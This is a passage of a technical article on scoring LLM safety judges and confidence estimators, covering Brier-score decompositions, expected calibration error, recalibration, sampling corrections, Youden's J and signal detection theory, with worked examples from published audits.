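Take all the cases that received one particular verdict. Let f be the probability that the verdict states, and r the share of these cases whose outcome was 1. Each case with outcome 1 has a squared error of (1 − f)², and each case with outcome 0 has a squared error of f². The average for this verdict is

r(1 − f)² + (1 − r)f² = (f − r)² + r(1 − r)

Both sides expand to f² − 2fr + r. The first term on the right, (f − r)², becomes zero if the judge states r instead of f. The second term remains because some cases with this verdict have outcome 1 and others have outcome 0.

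The next step is to average over all verdicts, weighting each by its share of the cases. The average of (f − r)² is the reliability term. The average of r(1 − r) splits once more. If b is the base rate, the average of r is b, and the average of r² is b² plus the average of (r − b)². So the average of r(1 − r) equals b(1 − b) minus the average of (r − b)², and the full result is

Brier score = average of (f − r)² − average of (r − b)² + b(1 − b)

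Resolution, the middle term, has a minus sign because a judge makes smaller errors if its verdicts sort the cases into groups with different outcome frequencies. Resolution can't exceed b(1 − b), which it reaches when all the cases within each group have the same outcome.

Siegert (2017), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gets the same terms by comparing the Brier scores of the original forecasts, the recalibrated forecasts (with r in place of f), and a constant forecast of the base rate. Reliability is the original score minus the recalibrated score. Uncertainty is the constant forecast's score, and resolution is that score minus the recalibrated score.

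Bröcker proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that a similar split exists for every strictly proper score, meaning one that gives forecasters their best expected result only if they state what they believe. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but it is infinite whenever a judge states 0 or 1 and is wrong, so the Brier score is more practical for bare labels.

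### The two judges again

Judges A and B gave only yes-or-no verdicts, which count as probabilities of 1 and 0. Each error then has a squared error of 1, so the Brier score equals the error rate, 0.153 for A and 0.105 for B. The split is as follows (calculated here from the counts that Collot and colleagues published):

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations among flagged responses | 32.1% | 40.5% |
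| Violations among passed responses | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| Reliability term | 0.09075 | 0.04251 |
| Resolution | 0.01386 | 0.01362 |
| Uncertainty | 0.07611 | 0.07611 |
| Brier score | 0.15300 | 0.10500 |

For Judge A, the reliability term is 0.196 × (1 − 0.321)² + 0.804 × (0 − 0.025)². Nearly all of it comes from the first product, because a flag counts as a forecast that a violation is certain, but only about one in three flagged responses is a violation. Judge B has the same problem, but it flags fewer responses and is right about a larger share of them.

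B's whole advantage is in the reliability term. If we replaced each verdict with the observed frequency of violations for that verdict (for A, 32.1% for a flag and 2.5% for a pass), A's Brier score would be 0.0623 and B's would be 0.0625. A's lead of 0.0002 is too small to matter, since missing one more violation would have lowered A's resolution to 0.0134, slightly below B's.

It is debatable whether the large reliability terms reflect faults in the judges, because they follow from reading a flag as "certainly a violation". A developer who intended a flag to mean "worth checking" would object to that reading, with some justification. The split shows that, in this case, the entire difference in accuracy depends on it.

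The uncertainty term, 0.0761, is also the score of a forecaster who says 8.3% every time. Both judges originally scored worse than this. After relabelling, both score about 18% better than the constant forecast. But even a flag then means a probability below 50%, so never flagging anything still gives the fewest errors.

Language models asked for probabilities can also score worse than a constant forecast of the base rate. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six models released between 2024 and 2025 on 3,000 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket. On questions resolved after mid-2025, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, had a Brier score of 0.234, worse than the 0.216 for always stating the base rate. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. The models saw only the question, and would probably have scored better with a search tool. The constant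 forecast also had an advantage, because Li and colleagues computed the base rate from the outcomes being forecast.

Better forecasts can have worse calibration. Brown describes two sets of aircraft icing forecasts, one made 12 to 18 hours ahead and the other 1 to 8 hours ahead. The short-term forecasts were less well calibrated, with a reliability term of 0.02 against 0.01. When the short-term forecast probability was 50%, icing occurred only about 25% of the time. But the short-term forecasts had higher resolution, 0.07 against 0.05, and were better relative to the base rate.

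### Refinement

If we stop the derivation before its last step, the error splits into two parts, the reliability term and the average of r(1 − r). *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) proves a similar split for all proper scores and treats the second part as a measure of refinement, which it defines by comparing calibrated forecasters.

One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if someone who sees only the first one's forecasts can imitate the second by changing them at random, with the results still calibrated. Random changes can't add information about the outcome. The least refined forecaster always states the base rate, which anyone can do while ignoring the forecasts they see. The most refined forecaster always says 0 or 1 and is always right.

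DeGroot and Fienberg describe the base-rate forecaster as "well-calibrated but clearly useless". The earlier classifier that scores every text 0.083 is an example. Its reliability term is zero, but so is its resolution.

For a calibrated forecaster, r equals f, so resolution is the variance of the forecasts. Among calibrated judges, those whose scores spread further from the base rate therefore have higher resolution. This doesn't apply to uncalibrated judges. Judges A and B output only 0 or 1, so their verdicts are as spread out as possible, but their resolution is still low.

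Refinement doesn't always rank two forecasters. After relabelling, A's pass and flag correspond to probabilities of 2.5% and 32.1%, and B's to 4.1% and 40.5%. A's pass is closer to 0 but B's flag is closer to 1, so neither judge is more refined than the other (worked out here with DeGroot and Fienberg's criterion). This is consistent with the earlier finding that the better judge depends on how a user weighs misses against false alarms. Resolution ranks the judges only because it weights distances from the base rate in a particular way, and other reasonable weightings could reverse the order.

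Under the same theory, averaging calibrated judges can produce a miscalibrated score. Suppose one judge is perfect and another always gives the base rate of 8.3%, so both are calibrated. Their average is 54.2% for every violation and 4.2% for everything else, which separates the classes perfectly but is badly calibrated. An averaged score therefore needs its own calibration check, even if every judge on the panel has passed one.

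### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning papers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort the cases into bins by stated confidence, often ten or fifteen bins of equal width. In each bin they take the absolute difference between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and then average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of cases. In the notation above:

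ECE = average of |f − r|

ECE measures the same gap as the reliability term, without squaring it, but does not measure resolution. *JUCAL* (2026), *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) and *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) all point out that a constant score equal to the overall accuracy gets an ECE of zero. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation* also notes that researchers still judge confidence scores mainly by calibration. Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of expert-level questions, reports a root-mean-square version of ECE.

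A good ECE also depends on the cases used to measure it. A constant score of 8.3% is perfectly calibrated on the two-judge data, but on a set with twice the share of violations, the same score would have an ECE of 0.083.

ECE can also jump after a tiny change in the scores, as *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) shows. Suppose half of all texts are harmful and a classifier scores every text 0.5, so its ECE is zero. If it instead scores harmful texts 0.501 and harmless ones 0.499, all of the 0.501 texts are harmful and none of the 0.499 texts are, so ECE rises to 0.499 even though the classifier now separates the classes perfectly.

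The reliability term also rises in this example, from 0 to 0.249, but resolution rises from 0 to 0.25, so the Brier score falls only slightly, from 0.250 to 0.249. Reporting reliability and resolution together prevents the misreading that ECE can cause here.

ECE can refer to either of two quantities. One uses the probability of the positive class, for example the probability that a text is harmful. The other uses the classifier's confidence in the label it chose. If a classifier gives a text a 10% chance of being harmful and labels it harmless, the first quantity uses 10% and the second uses 90%.

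The two versions of ECE can give different results. Suppose a classifier scores 100 texts at 0.9, of which 80 are harmful, and another 100 at 0.1, of which none are harmful. It has 90% confidence in each of its 200 labels, and 180 of them are right. If the bins depend on confidence in the chosen label, ECE is zero, because overconfidence in the "harmful" labels cancels out underconfidence in the "safe" ones. The version for the positive class gives an ECE of 0.1, because the predicted probability of harm is ten points too high in both groups.

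Someone who sets a threshold on the probability of harm needs the positive-class version. The difference matters most when harm is rare, because confident, correct verdicts on harmless text can then dominate the average. For hard verdicts such as those of Judges A and B, both versions equal the error rate.

### A prompted judge and a trained confidence score

ECE and resolution can rank the same scores very differently. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compared eight ways to estimate whether a language model's answer is correct, with the aim of letting software act on high-scoring answers and sending the rest to a person.

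The answers came from Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight model with about two billion parameters. It answered 10,705 test questions. Most of them (98.5%) came from SQuAD, where each answer is a phrase in a given passage, and the other 164 came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A program compared the model's answers with reference answers and marked 81% as correct.

For the prompted judge, Alves and Vermeersch called the same 2B model again and asked it for a short reason and a probability that the answer was correct. Their own method was a "confidence head", a linear classifier with 2,305 parameters that takes the model's internal state at the end of the answer as its input. They trained it on about 75,000 graded answers. Other methods included the average probability of the answer's tokens, a probability the model stated with its answer, and Laya, a separate model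 designed to output probabilities for simple decisions.

| Score | ECE | Reliability term | Resolution | Brier score | Brier score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence head | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Token probability | 0.11 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Laya | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Prompted judge | 0.07 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Probability stated with the answer | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
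| Always the base rate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | – |

The prompted judge looks three times as good as the head by ECE. The head's Brier score is no better than a constant forecast's, because its reliability term cancels out its resolution. But the head has more than twice the judge's resolution, and its Brier score is the lowest of all once rescaling removes the reliability terms.

If 95% of the answers that skip human review must be correct, 62.1% of answers can skip it with the head, 15.4% with the token probability, and 0.5% with the judge.

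The judge used only 13 distinct scores for all 10,705 answers and gave most of them the same score. No threshold can separate answers that share a score. A judge can still have high resolution with few scores, since a perfect judge would need only two. Laya's scores covered a continuous range but had the same low resolution, so having many distinct scores doesn't guarantee high resolution.

Judges' scores bunch together in other settings too. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that when models rated responses without a reference answer, the ratings clustered near the top of the scale and often tied. Across ten repeats of each rating, at least one in five ratings differed from the most frequent one, so some of the small differences between scores are noise.

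Alves and Vermeersch's results are weak evidence about strong judges. The judge was the same 2B model that had written the answers, and a larger one might have much higher resolution. The head had also been trained on graded answers like those in the test, and the judge had not. On the 164 TruthfulQA answers, the judge separated correct from incorrect answers about as well as the head. On six other question sets, the head still ranked answers best, but at the 95% target only 20.7% of them could skip review, even with a new threshold chosen on those sets.

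Part of the head's poor calibration came from the grading. Its training questions had one reference answer each, but the test questions often had several, so the grading program accepted more answers during the test. Using a single reference throughout would have roughly halved the head's reliability term, to 0.03. As with the human labels discussed earlier, a change in how the auditor defines a correct outcome can look like a fault in the forecasts.

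### What recalibration can fix

Recalibration replaces each score with another one, using a map learned from labelled cases. For a judge with two or three verdicts, the auditor can replace each verdict with the observed frequency of the outcome among the cases that received it. A judge with many possible scores needs a smoother map, because too few cases share any one score.

Temperature scaling, the simplest recalibration method, converts a probability p to its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), divides them by a number T, and converts the result back. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.25. This helps a judge that is overconfident in both directions. But a score of 0.5 never moves, so temperature scaling can't correct a judge that overstates the probability of harm at every score.

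Platt scaling, which Alves and Vermeersch used, multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, which can shift all scores up or down. The scaling reduced the head's ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 and its reliability term from 0.07 to 0.0001. To avoid testing the scaling on the same answers used to fit it, they divided the answers into ten parts and rescaled each part using the two numbers fitted to the other nine.

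Isotonic regression assumes nothing about the shape of the map except that a higher score can't mean a lower probability. It starts from the observed frequency at each score. Wherever the frequency falls as the score rises, it merges the two neighboring groups and uses their joint frequency, repeating until no falls remain.

Dimitriadis and colleagues applied isotonic regression to a European weather model's rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger. Each forecast was the share of the model's 52 simulations with rain. Isotonic regression mapped all forecasts between 17% and 38% to 12.5%, and all between 40% and 81% to 48.1%. The original forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 of a constant forecast. Without the miscalibration the score would have been 0.200, though the researchers fitted and tested the map on the same 86 days.

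**Rescaling didn't change the ranking.** Alves and Vermeersch measured ranking with the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Rescaling that always maps higher scores to higher values leaves every such comparison unchanged. AUC was 0.88 for the head and 0.72 for the judge, both before and after rescaling. *EpiCaR* (2026) also notes that changing the temperature doesn't affect AUC.

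Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, proved the corresponding result for thresholds. If a map never reverses the order of two scores, any threshold on the new scores selects the same cases as some threshold on the old ones. Recalibrating a classifier this way therefore gives an auditor no new combinations of sensitivity and false-positive rate. Isotonic regression can remove some combinations by giving neighbouring scores the same value.

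A map that reverses the order of verdicts can improve the ranking. In the CASCADE audit, 54.9% of the texts the system denied were malicious, compared with 95.5% of those it referred to a person. Replacing each verdict with the observed frequency of malicious texts in its group correctly ranks referrals above denials. Resolution stays the same because it depends on how the verdicts group the cases, not on the number attached to each group.

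Isotonic regression would have hidden a real fault in the system by merging referrals and denials into one group that was 94.9% malicious (calculated here). Dimitriadis and colleagues defend assuming a rising curve on the grounds that practitioners routinely dismiss falling ones as artifacts. The assumption is usually reasonable for a numerical score, but an auditor should look at the raw frequencies first if the verdicts are named categories.

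Charpentier and Fernandes Machado also divide the error that remains after recalibration into a part due to information that the judge could have used but its score doesn't reflect, and a part due to uncertainty that no judge with the same input could remove. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of text, one harmful 90% of the time and the other 10%, and a judge scores both at 0.5. It is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25. A judge that scored the two kinds at 0.9 and 0.1 would have a Brier score of 0.09, so 0.16 of the first judge's error comes from not distinguishing them.

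An audit table can't provide this split, because it records only verdicts and outcomes. To estimate it, an auditor needs a stronger model or a detailed set of features to approximate the true probability for each text. Without that, if they find low resolution, they can't tell whether the judge is weak or the task is one on which even experts would disagree.

Raising resolution requires a different score. Alves and Vermeersch got one from the model's internal state. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) got others by asking 12 models to rate their own work on 38 tasks for confidence, effort, ability and four other qualities. Effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did, and using the best rating for each model raised AUC by about 7 to 10 points on average. Some of that gain may come from choosing the best rating after seeing the results.

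### Bins and small samples

Murphy's formula is exact when a judge gives only a few distinct scores. If nearly every case has its own score, the auditor has to sort the scores into bins, and the number of bins affects the result. At either extreme, every judge gets the same resolution on the same cases. With a single bin, resolution is zero. With one case per bin, every observed frequency is 0 or 1, so resolution equals uncertainty, its largest possible value, and the reliability term equals the whole Brier score.

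Ordinary choices of the number of bins can matter too. For another set of the Niamey forecasts, Dimitriadis and colleagues drew reliability diagrams, which plot observed frequencies against stated probabilities. The diagrams looked drastically different with 9, 10 and 11 bins. With bins, the three terms also usually don't add up to the Brier score, because the formula replaces each score with its bin's average. Siegert's differences between scores avoid this problem if the auditor uses the original, unbinned scores in the first difference.

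**Sampling error.** Small samples make calibration look worse than it is. Suppose a judge is perfectly calibrated and uses the ten scores 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If n cases have score f, the observed frequency at that score still varies by chance, with variance f(1 − f)/n. In an audit of 200 cases, the expected reliability term is therefore about 0.008 (calculated here), although the true value is zero. That is more than the 0.005 measured for Laya on 10,705 answers. Reliability terms from audits of very different sizes are comparable only after correcting for this effect.

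Chance also spreads the observed frequencies away from the base rate, which would raise this judge's measured resolution by about 0.007 at a base rate of 50%. Ferro and Fricker (2012) showed that the usual formulas overstate the reliability term, understate uncertainty, and can either overstate or understate resolution. They also proved that no decomposition is completely free of bias.

A simple correction removes most of the bias in the reliability term. For a score f with n cases and observed frequency r, the auditor subtracts r(1 − r)/(n − 1) from the squared gap (f − r)² before averaging. The corrected term can be slightly negative, which means the gaps are no larger than chance would produce. The correction can't be computed for scores that occur only once and is unreliable for scores with only a few cases.

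The bias is negligible for Judges A and B because each has only two verdicts and 1,000 cases. Correcting it lowers A's reliability term by about 0.0002. But the observed frequencies are still uncertain. Of the 196 cases A flagged, 63 were violations, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 26% to 39%. This matters to anyone who plans to treat a flag from A as a 32.1% chance of a violation.

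**Isotonic reliability diagrams.** Dimitriadis and colleagues propose a method called CORP, which uses isotonic regression to choose the bins. Each flat section of the fitted curve becomes a bin, so the auditor doesn't have to choose the number of bins. The three terms add up exactly, and the miscalibration and resolution terms are never negative. When a judge has few distinct scores and the observed frequencies never fall as the score rises, CORP gives the same answer as Murphy's formula.

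The curve that CORP fits follows some of the noise in the sample, so even a calibrated judge will usually show a little miscalibration. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore add bands to the diagram. A consistency band shows how far a calibrated judge's curve would typically stray from the diagonal. A confidence band surrounds the fitted curve and shows where the true curve plausibly lies.

**Bootstrap intervals.** To get an interval for resolution or reliability, an auditor can repeatedly draw cases at random from the audit set, with replacement, and recompute the terms each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each recomputation should repeat every step that used the data, including the choice of bins. A comparison of two judges should use the same cases for both in each draw.

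Dimitriadis and colleagues warn that their bands assume independent, or at least exchangeable, cases. AI audits often violate this assumption by including several responses to the same prompt. If a prompt contains an ambiguous term, a judge may misread every response to that prompt in the same way. The remedy is to draw prompts at random and keep all the responses to each one.

Grouping can widen the intervals a lot. With ten responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between the errors on any two of them, the variance of an average error is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times what it would be for independent cases. A thousand responses then carry about as much information as 270 independent ones. Alves and Vermeersch drew answers individually, but SQuAD has several questions about the same passage, so their intervals may be somewhat too narrow.

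Resampling also adds noise, which inflates the reliability term. The rescaled confidence head has a reliability term of 0.0001, at the bottom of its interval of 0.0001 to 0.0005. With ten bins and 10,705 answers, a perfectly calibrated score could easily produce a value of 0.0001 or 0.0002 by chance (calculated here), so these data are no evidence that the rescaled head is still miscalibrated.

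## Splitting the error by true class: likelihoods and the base rate

An auditor can group responses by true class rather than by the judge's verdict. In the two-judge example, Judge A flagged 75.9% of the 83 violations and 14.5% of the 917 harmless responses, while Judge B flagged 56.6% and 7.5%. Murphy and Winkler called such shares, p(f | x), likelihoods. An auditor can rebuild the whole table from the likelihoods and the base rate, and can also use them to split the Brier score in a second way.

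### The second decomposition

Take all the cases in one true class, where x is either 0 or 1, and let m be the average verdict in that class. Individual verdicts scatter around m, and m itself lies some distance from x. The mean squared error in the class is therefore

variance of the verdicts within the class + (m − x)²

Averaging over the two classes, weighted by their size, gives the whole Brier score. The average variance within the classes equals the variance of all the verdicts minus the variance between the class averages. If a is the average of all verdicts, the result is

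Brier score = variance of verdicts + average of (m − x)² − average of (m − a)²

The middle term is the squared bias within each true class, and the last is discrimination. With two classes, the last term simplifies to b(1 − b)(m₁ − m₀)², where b is the base rate and m₁ and m₀ are the average verdicts for violations and harmless cases. When the verdicts are bare labels, m₁ is the sensitivity and m₀ the false-positive rate, so m₁ − m₀ is Youden's J. *General decompositions of MSE-based skill scores* (Murphy, 1996) presents both this split and the split by verdict, and illustrates them with yes-or-no forecasts.

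For the two judges and two extreme cases, the terms are as follows (calculated here from the counts of Collot and colleagues, and rounded):

| | Judge A | Judge B | Perfect judge | Never flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of verdicts | 0.1576 | 0.1025 | 0.0761 | 0 |
| Squared bias within classes | 0.0241 | 0.0208 | 0 | 0.0830 |
| Discrimination | 0.0287 | 0.0184 | 0.0761 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.1530 | 0.1050 | 0 | 0.0830 |

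The variance of the verdicts adds to the error, but a judge has to vary its verdicts to tell the classes apart. A perfect judge's verdicts vary as much as the outcomes do, and discrimination cancels all of that variance because the verdicts differ only when the classes do. For Judge A, discrimination cancels only 18% of the variance.

The bias term is also easy to misread because it doesn't disappear when a judge is well calibrated. Suppose we relabel A's flag as 32.1% and its pass as 2.5%, which makes it perfectly calibrated on these cases. Violations then score 25% on average and harmless responses 6.8%, whereas the ideal scores are 100% and 0%. No calibrated relabelling can reach those ideals, because a judge that can't fully separate the classes has to give some cases intermediate scores.

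The aircraft icing forecasts that Brown describes illustrate the same terms with real probabilities. In the longer-range forecasts, the average probability was 59% when icing occurred and 45% when it didn't. In the short-term forecasts, these averages were 66% and 37%. The difference between the averages roughly doubled, from 14 to 29 points, and the discrimination term rose from 0.005 to 0.019 (calculated here). Squared bias within the classes fell from 0.185 to 0.129.

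Terminology varies. The file *evaluator_brier.cpp*, in hydrology software from the French institute Irstea, labels the three terms sharpness, type 2 bias and discrimination. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) uses "discrimination" for what Murphy called resolution. The word "likelihood" is also disputed. Statisticians since R. A. Fisher have used it for the probability of the observed data as a function of an unknown parameter, and *A note on the use of the word 'likelihood'* strongly advises forecast verifiers to drop Murphy and Winkler's usage.

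### Why discrimination and resolution can differ

Judge A's discrimination is 56% higher than B's, but its resolution is only 2% higher. Both measures depend on how closely verdicts and outcomes move together. The squared correlation between them is 0.182 for A and 0.179 for B. For a judge with two possible verdicts,

discrimination = squared correlation × variance of verdicts

resolution = squared correlation × variance of outcomes

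Both judges are scored against the same outcomes, so their resolution differs only as much as their squared correlations do. But the variance of A's verdicts is 54% larger than that of B's, because A flags 19.6% of responses and B flags 11.6%. This difference in variance accounts for nearly all of A's lead in discrimination.

A's extra flags catch 16 more violations, which moves the class averages further apart, but they also include 64 harmless responses, which makes each flag less informative. The 16 violations raise discrimination much more than the 64 harmless responses lower it, because 64 is a small share of the 917 harmless responses. Resolution depends on the makeup of the flagged group, where 64 more harmless responses make a large difference.

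If we relabel both judges' scores so that they are calibrated, the gap between the class averages is 18.2 points for A and 17.9 for B, so the two measures agree again. With more than two possible scores, resolution can be higher than the formula above gives, because resolution also reflects patterns that a correlation misses.

### Youden's J and comparisons between models

Collot and colleagues argue for choosing judges by J because of what evaluators do with them. An evaluator usually wants to know whether one model breaks the rules more often than another. If a model's true violation rate is v, the judge flags a share

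sensitivity × v + false-positive rate × (1 − v)

of its responses. If we subtract this expression for one model from the same expression for another, the constant part cancels, leaving J times the true difference. A judge with J = 0.6 therefore turns a ten-point difference into six points, and a judge with J = 0 makes all models look alike. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, equals (J + 1)/2 and ranks judges identically. Accuracy, precision and F1 also depend on how many violations the audit set happens to contain.

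They tested this in a simulation with 100,000 runs. Each run had five models, with violation rates between 1% and 50%, and three judges, whose sensitivity and false-positive rate could be anything from 0 to 1. The best judge was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. A separate simulated audit set then served to pick a judge by each of four metrics:

| Metric | Picked the best judge | Average loss in share of pairs ordered correctly |
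|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 (average of the F1 scores of both classes) | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

The paper's main text gives sample sizes of 200 responses per model and 800 labelled examples, but its appendix gives 2,000 of each. Balanced accuracy stayed ahead when the team varied both sample sizes, and its lead over accuracy grew as violations became rarer in the audit set.

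The simulated judges are a bigger concern. Because sensitivity and false-positive rate are drawn from the same range, half of the judges flag harmless responses more often than violations, and such a judge tends to rank models backwards. Its accuracy can still be higher than that of a much better judge. On an audit set with 10% violations, a judge that flags 5% of violations and 10% of harmless responses has an accuracy of 81.5%, while a judge that flags 90% of violations and 30% of harmless responses has an accuracy of only 72%. Choosing by J rules out the backwards judge. But few teams would have such a judge on their shortlist, so the simulation is less informative about choosing between two decent ones.

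The argument from shrinkage also leaves out sampling error, which depends on the judge too. Suppose two models have violation rates of 10% and 5%. On average, Judge A would flag 20.64% and 17.57% of their responses, and Judge B 12.43% and 9.98%. The difference is larger with A, about 3.1 points compared with 2.5, but a rate near 20% varies more from sample to sample than one near 11%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator would need about 2,570 responses per model with A, 2,590 with B and 430 with a perfect judge (calculated here for independent samples). So A's higher J gives almost no advantage in this comparison.

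In another example from the same paper, the judge with the higher J is worse at comparing models. One judge catches 25% of violations and wrongly flags 2.5% of harmless responses, so its J is 0.225. The other catches 20% and wrongly flags none, so its J is 0.200. Collot and colleagues prefer the first. But to detect the difference between models with violation rates of 25% and 15%, the first judge would need about 2,010 responses per model and the second about 1,500 (calculated here).

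Resolution gives the right answer in both examples. A and B have nearly the same resolution, and in the second example the judge without false alarms has the higher resolution, 0.027 against 0.020. Resolution works here because it compares the squared signal with the variance of the verdicts, and that ratio largely determines the sample size. The simulation's four metrics did not include resolution.

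J may still be the better guide when responses are plentiful and the main worry is that the judge treats some models slightly differently from others, for instance by favoring models from its own family. More data doesn't remove that error, but with a larger J, the true difference between models has a larger effect on the judge's results relative to the error. Collot and colleagues list such favoritism as a limitation because their derivation assumes the same error rates for every model.

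The audit set's 83 violations are also too few to measure J precisely. A's J is 0.12 higher than B's, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.27 if the judges' errors are unrelated (calculated here). The interval is narrower if the judges tend to make the same errors.

### What J assumes about costs

Someone who uses a judge to moderate content cares how much harm each error does. Choosing the highest J minimizes the sum of the miss rate and the false-positive rate. In the two-judge example, each miss adds 1/83 to this sum and each false alarm adds 1/917, so one miss counts as much as about 11 false alarms.

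Youden's J treats one miss as equal to (1 − b)/b false alarms, where b is the base rate. If violations make up one case in 1,000, one miss counts as much as 999 false alarms. W. J. Youden, who proposed the index in 1950, wrote that it "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives", but Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that this holds only when the base rate is 50%.

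J gives a missed lung cancer a different weight in men and women merely because the disease is more common in men, and Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist doing the same. He objects to using J by default but accepts it in some cases, since a screening program for a rare disease may well want to weigh misses heavily, particularly if a positive result only means a visit to a doctor.

**Sufficiency.** Statisticians call one judge sufficient for another if it is at least as good for every decision, whatever the losses and base rate. The test is whether randomly changing the first judge's forecasts can imitate the second's. DeGroot and Fienberg used the same test to compare the refinement of calibrated forecasters, but sufficiency doesn't require the judges to be calibrated.

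Neither A nor B passes this test. If we ignored a random 48% of A's flags, its false-positive rate would fall to B's 7.5%, but it would catch 39% of violations, compared with B's 57%. If we flagged a random 44% of the responses that B did not flag, its sensitivity would rise to A's 76%, but it would flag 49% of harmless responses, compared with A's 14.5%.

A shortcut for yes-or-no judges is to compare their likelihood ratios for a flag and for a pass. One judge is sufficient for another only if it is at least as good on both ratios. A flag from A is 5.2 times as likely for a violation as for a harmless response, and a flag from B is 7.5 times as likely, so B's flag is stronger evidence of a violation. A pass from A is 0.28 times as likely for a violation as for a harmless response, and a pass from B is 0.47 times as likely, so A's pass is stronger evidence of harmlessness.

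These ratios also connect the two factorizations. The base-rate odds that a response is a violation are 83 to 917, or 0.0905. Multiplying them by A's ratio of 5.23 gives odds of 0.474, or a probability of 32.1%, which is the share of A's flags that are violations.

For judges with two verdicts, sensitivity and false-positive rate are enough to determine whether one judge is sufficient for another. With more verdicts, this is much harder to determine. Murphy warns that a better overall score, or even a better value on every term of a decomposition, generally doesn't establish sufficiency.

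**The break-even point.** When neither judge is sufficient for the other, the choice depends on costs. Suppose a missed violation is k times as bad as a false alarm. A misses fewer violations by 19.3 percentage points but has a false-positive rate 7.0 points higher, so A is preferable if

k > (1 − b)/b × 0.0698/0.1928

At the base rate of 8.3%, this gives the ratio of four found earlier. If one response in 1,000 is a violation, the threshold rises to about 362, because there are many more harmless responses to flag by mistake for each violation caught.

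The same calculation can include the options of flagging nothing and flagging everything. The table shows which values of k make each option the cheapest (calculated here, assuming that both judges keep their error rates at every base rate, which the next section examines):

| Base rate | Flag nothing | Judge B | Judge A | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 0.13 | 0.13 to 0.36 | 0.36 to 3.5 | above 3.5 |
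| 8.3% | below 1.5 | 1.5 to 4 | 4 to 39 | above 39 |
| 0.1% | below 133 | 133 to 362 | 362 to 3,540 | above 3,540 |

A has the higher J in every row, because the ratio of miss weight to false-alarm weight implied by J always lies inside A's range. A platform where violations are rare and a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm should still choose B.

### Signal detection theory

A and B differ in how readily they flag a response, and possibly in how well they tell violations from harmless text. J depends on both. Signal detection theory, which comes from research on how people perceive faint signals, is meant to separate them. Ian Mason introduced it to meteorology in 1982.

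The theory assumes that each case gives the judge some amount of evidence. The evidence is normally distributed within each class, with a higher average for violations than for harmless cases and, in the simplest version, the same spread for both. The judge flags every case whose evidence exceeds a threshold.

The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"). Psychologists call it sensitivity, but that word also means the share of violations a judge catches. The threshold's position is the criterion, c. It is zero halfway between the averages, where the two error rates are equal, and positive if the judge flags less often than it would at that point.

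Both follow from the two rates. Let z(p) be the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-positive rate)

c = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(false-positive rate)]

For Judge A, z(0.759) is 0.703 and z(0.145) is −1.058, so d′ is 1.76 and c is 0.18. For Judge B, d′ is 1.60 and c is 0.64 (both calculated here). On this account, the judges differ mainly in their thresholds. The gap of 0.16 in d′ is smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.2 if the judges' errors are unrelated.

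If A outputs a score, its owner can move the threshold. Under the theory's assumptions, raising the threshold until A's false-positive rate fell to B's 7.5% would leave A with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with B's 57%. An auditor who has the scores should test the new threshold on the labelled cases instead of relying on the formula. But many published audits give only one pair of rates, so their readers can only use the formula.

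The formulas fail if a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the number flagged in each class and one case to the class total. This caps d′ at a value that depends on the size of the audit. A judge that makes no errors gets a d′ of 3.6 on 8 unsafe and 20 safe requests, but 6.0 on 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests (calculated here).

**System prompts.** In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (November 2026) applied the theory to refusals by 13 language models, counting each refusal as a verdict that the request was unsafe. They wrote 72 system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. The prompts came in eight families, such as "answer first", "refuse first" and "clarify first", and three levels of clarity, from vague to explicit with a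 fallback rule for uncertain cases. Ten open-weight models received 600 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones under each prompt.

The prompts mostly moved the threshold. The table gives partial eta squared, a measure of how much of the variation a factor explains once the other factors are set aside:

| Factor | Effect on d′ | Effect on c |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
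| Prompt clarity | 0.014 | 0.188 |

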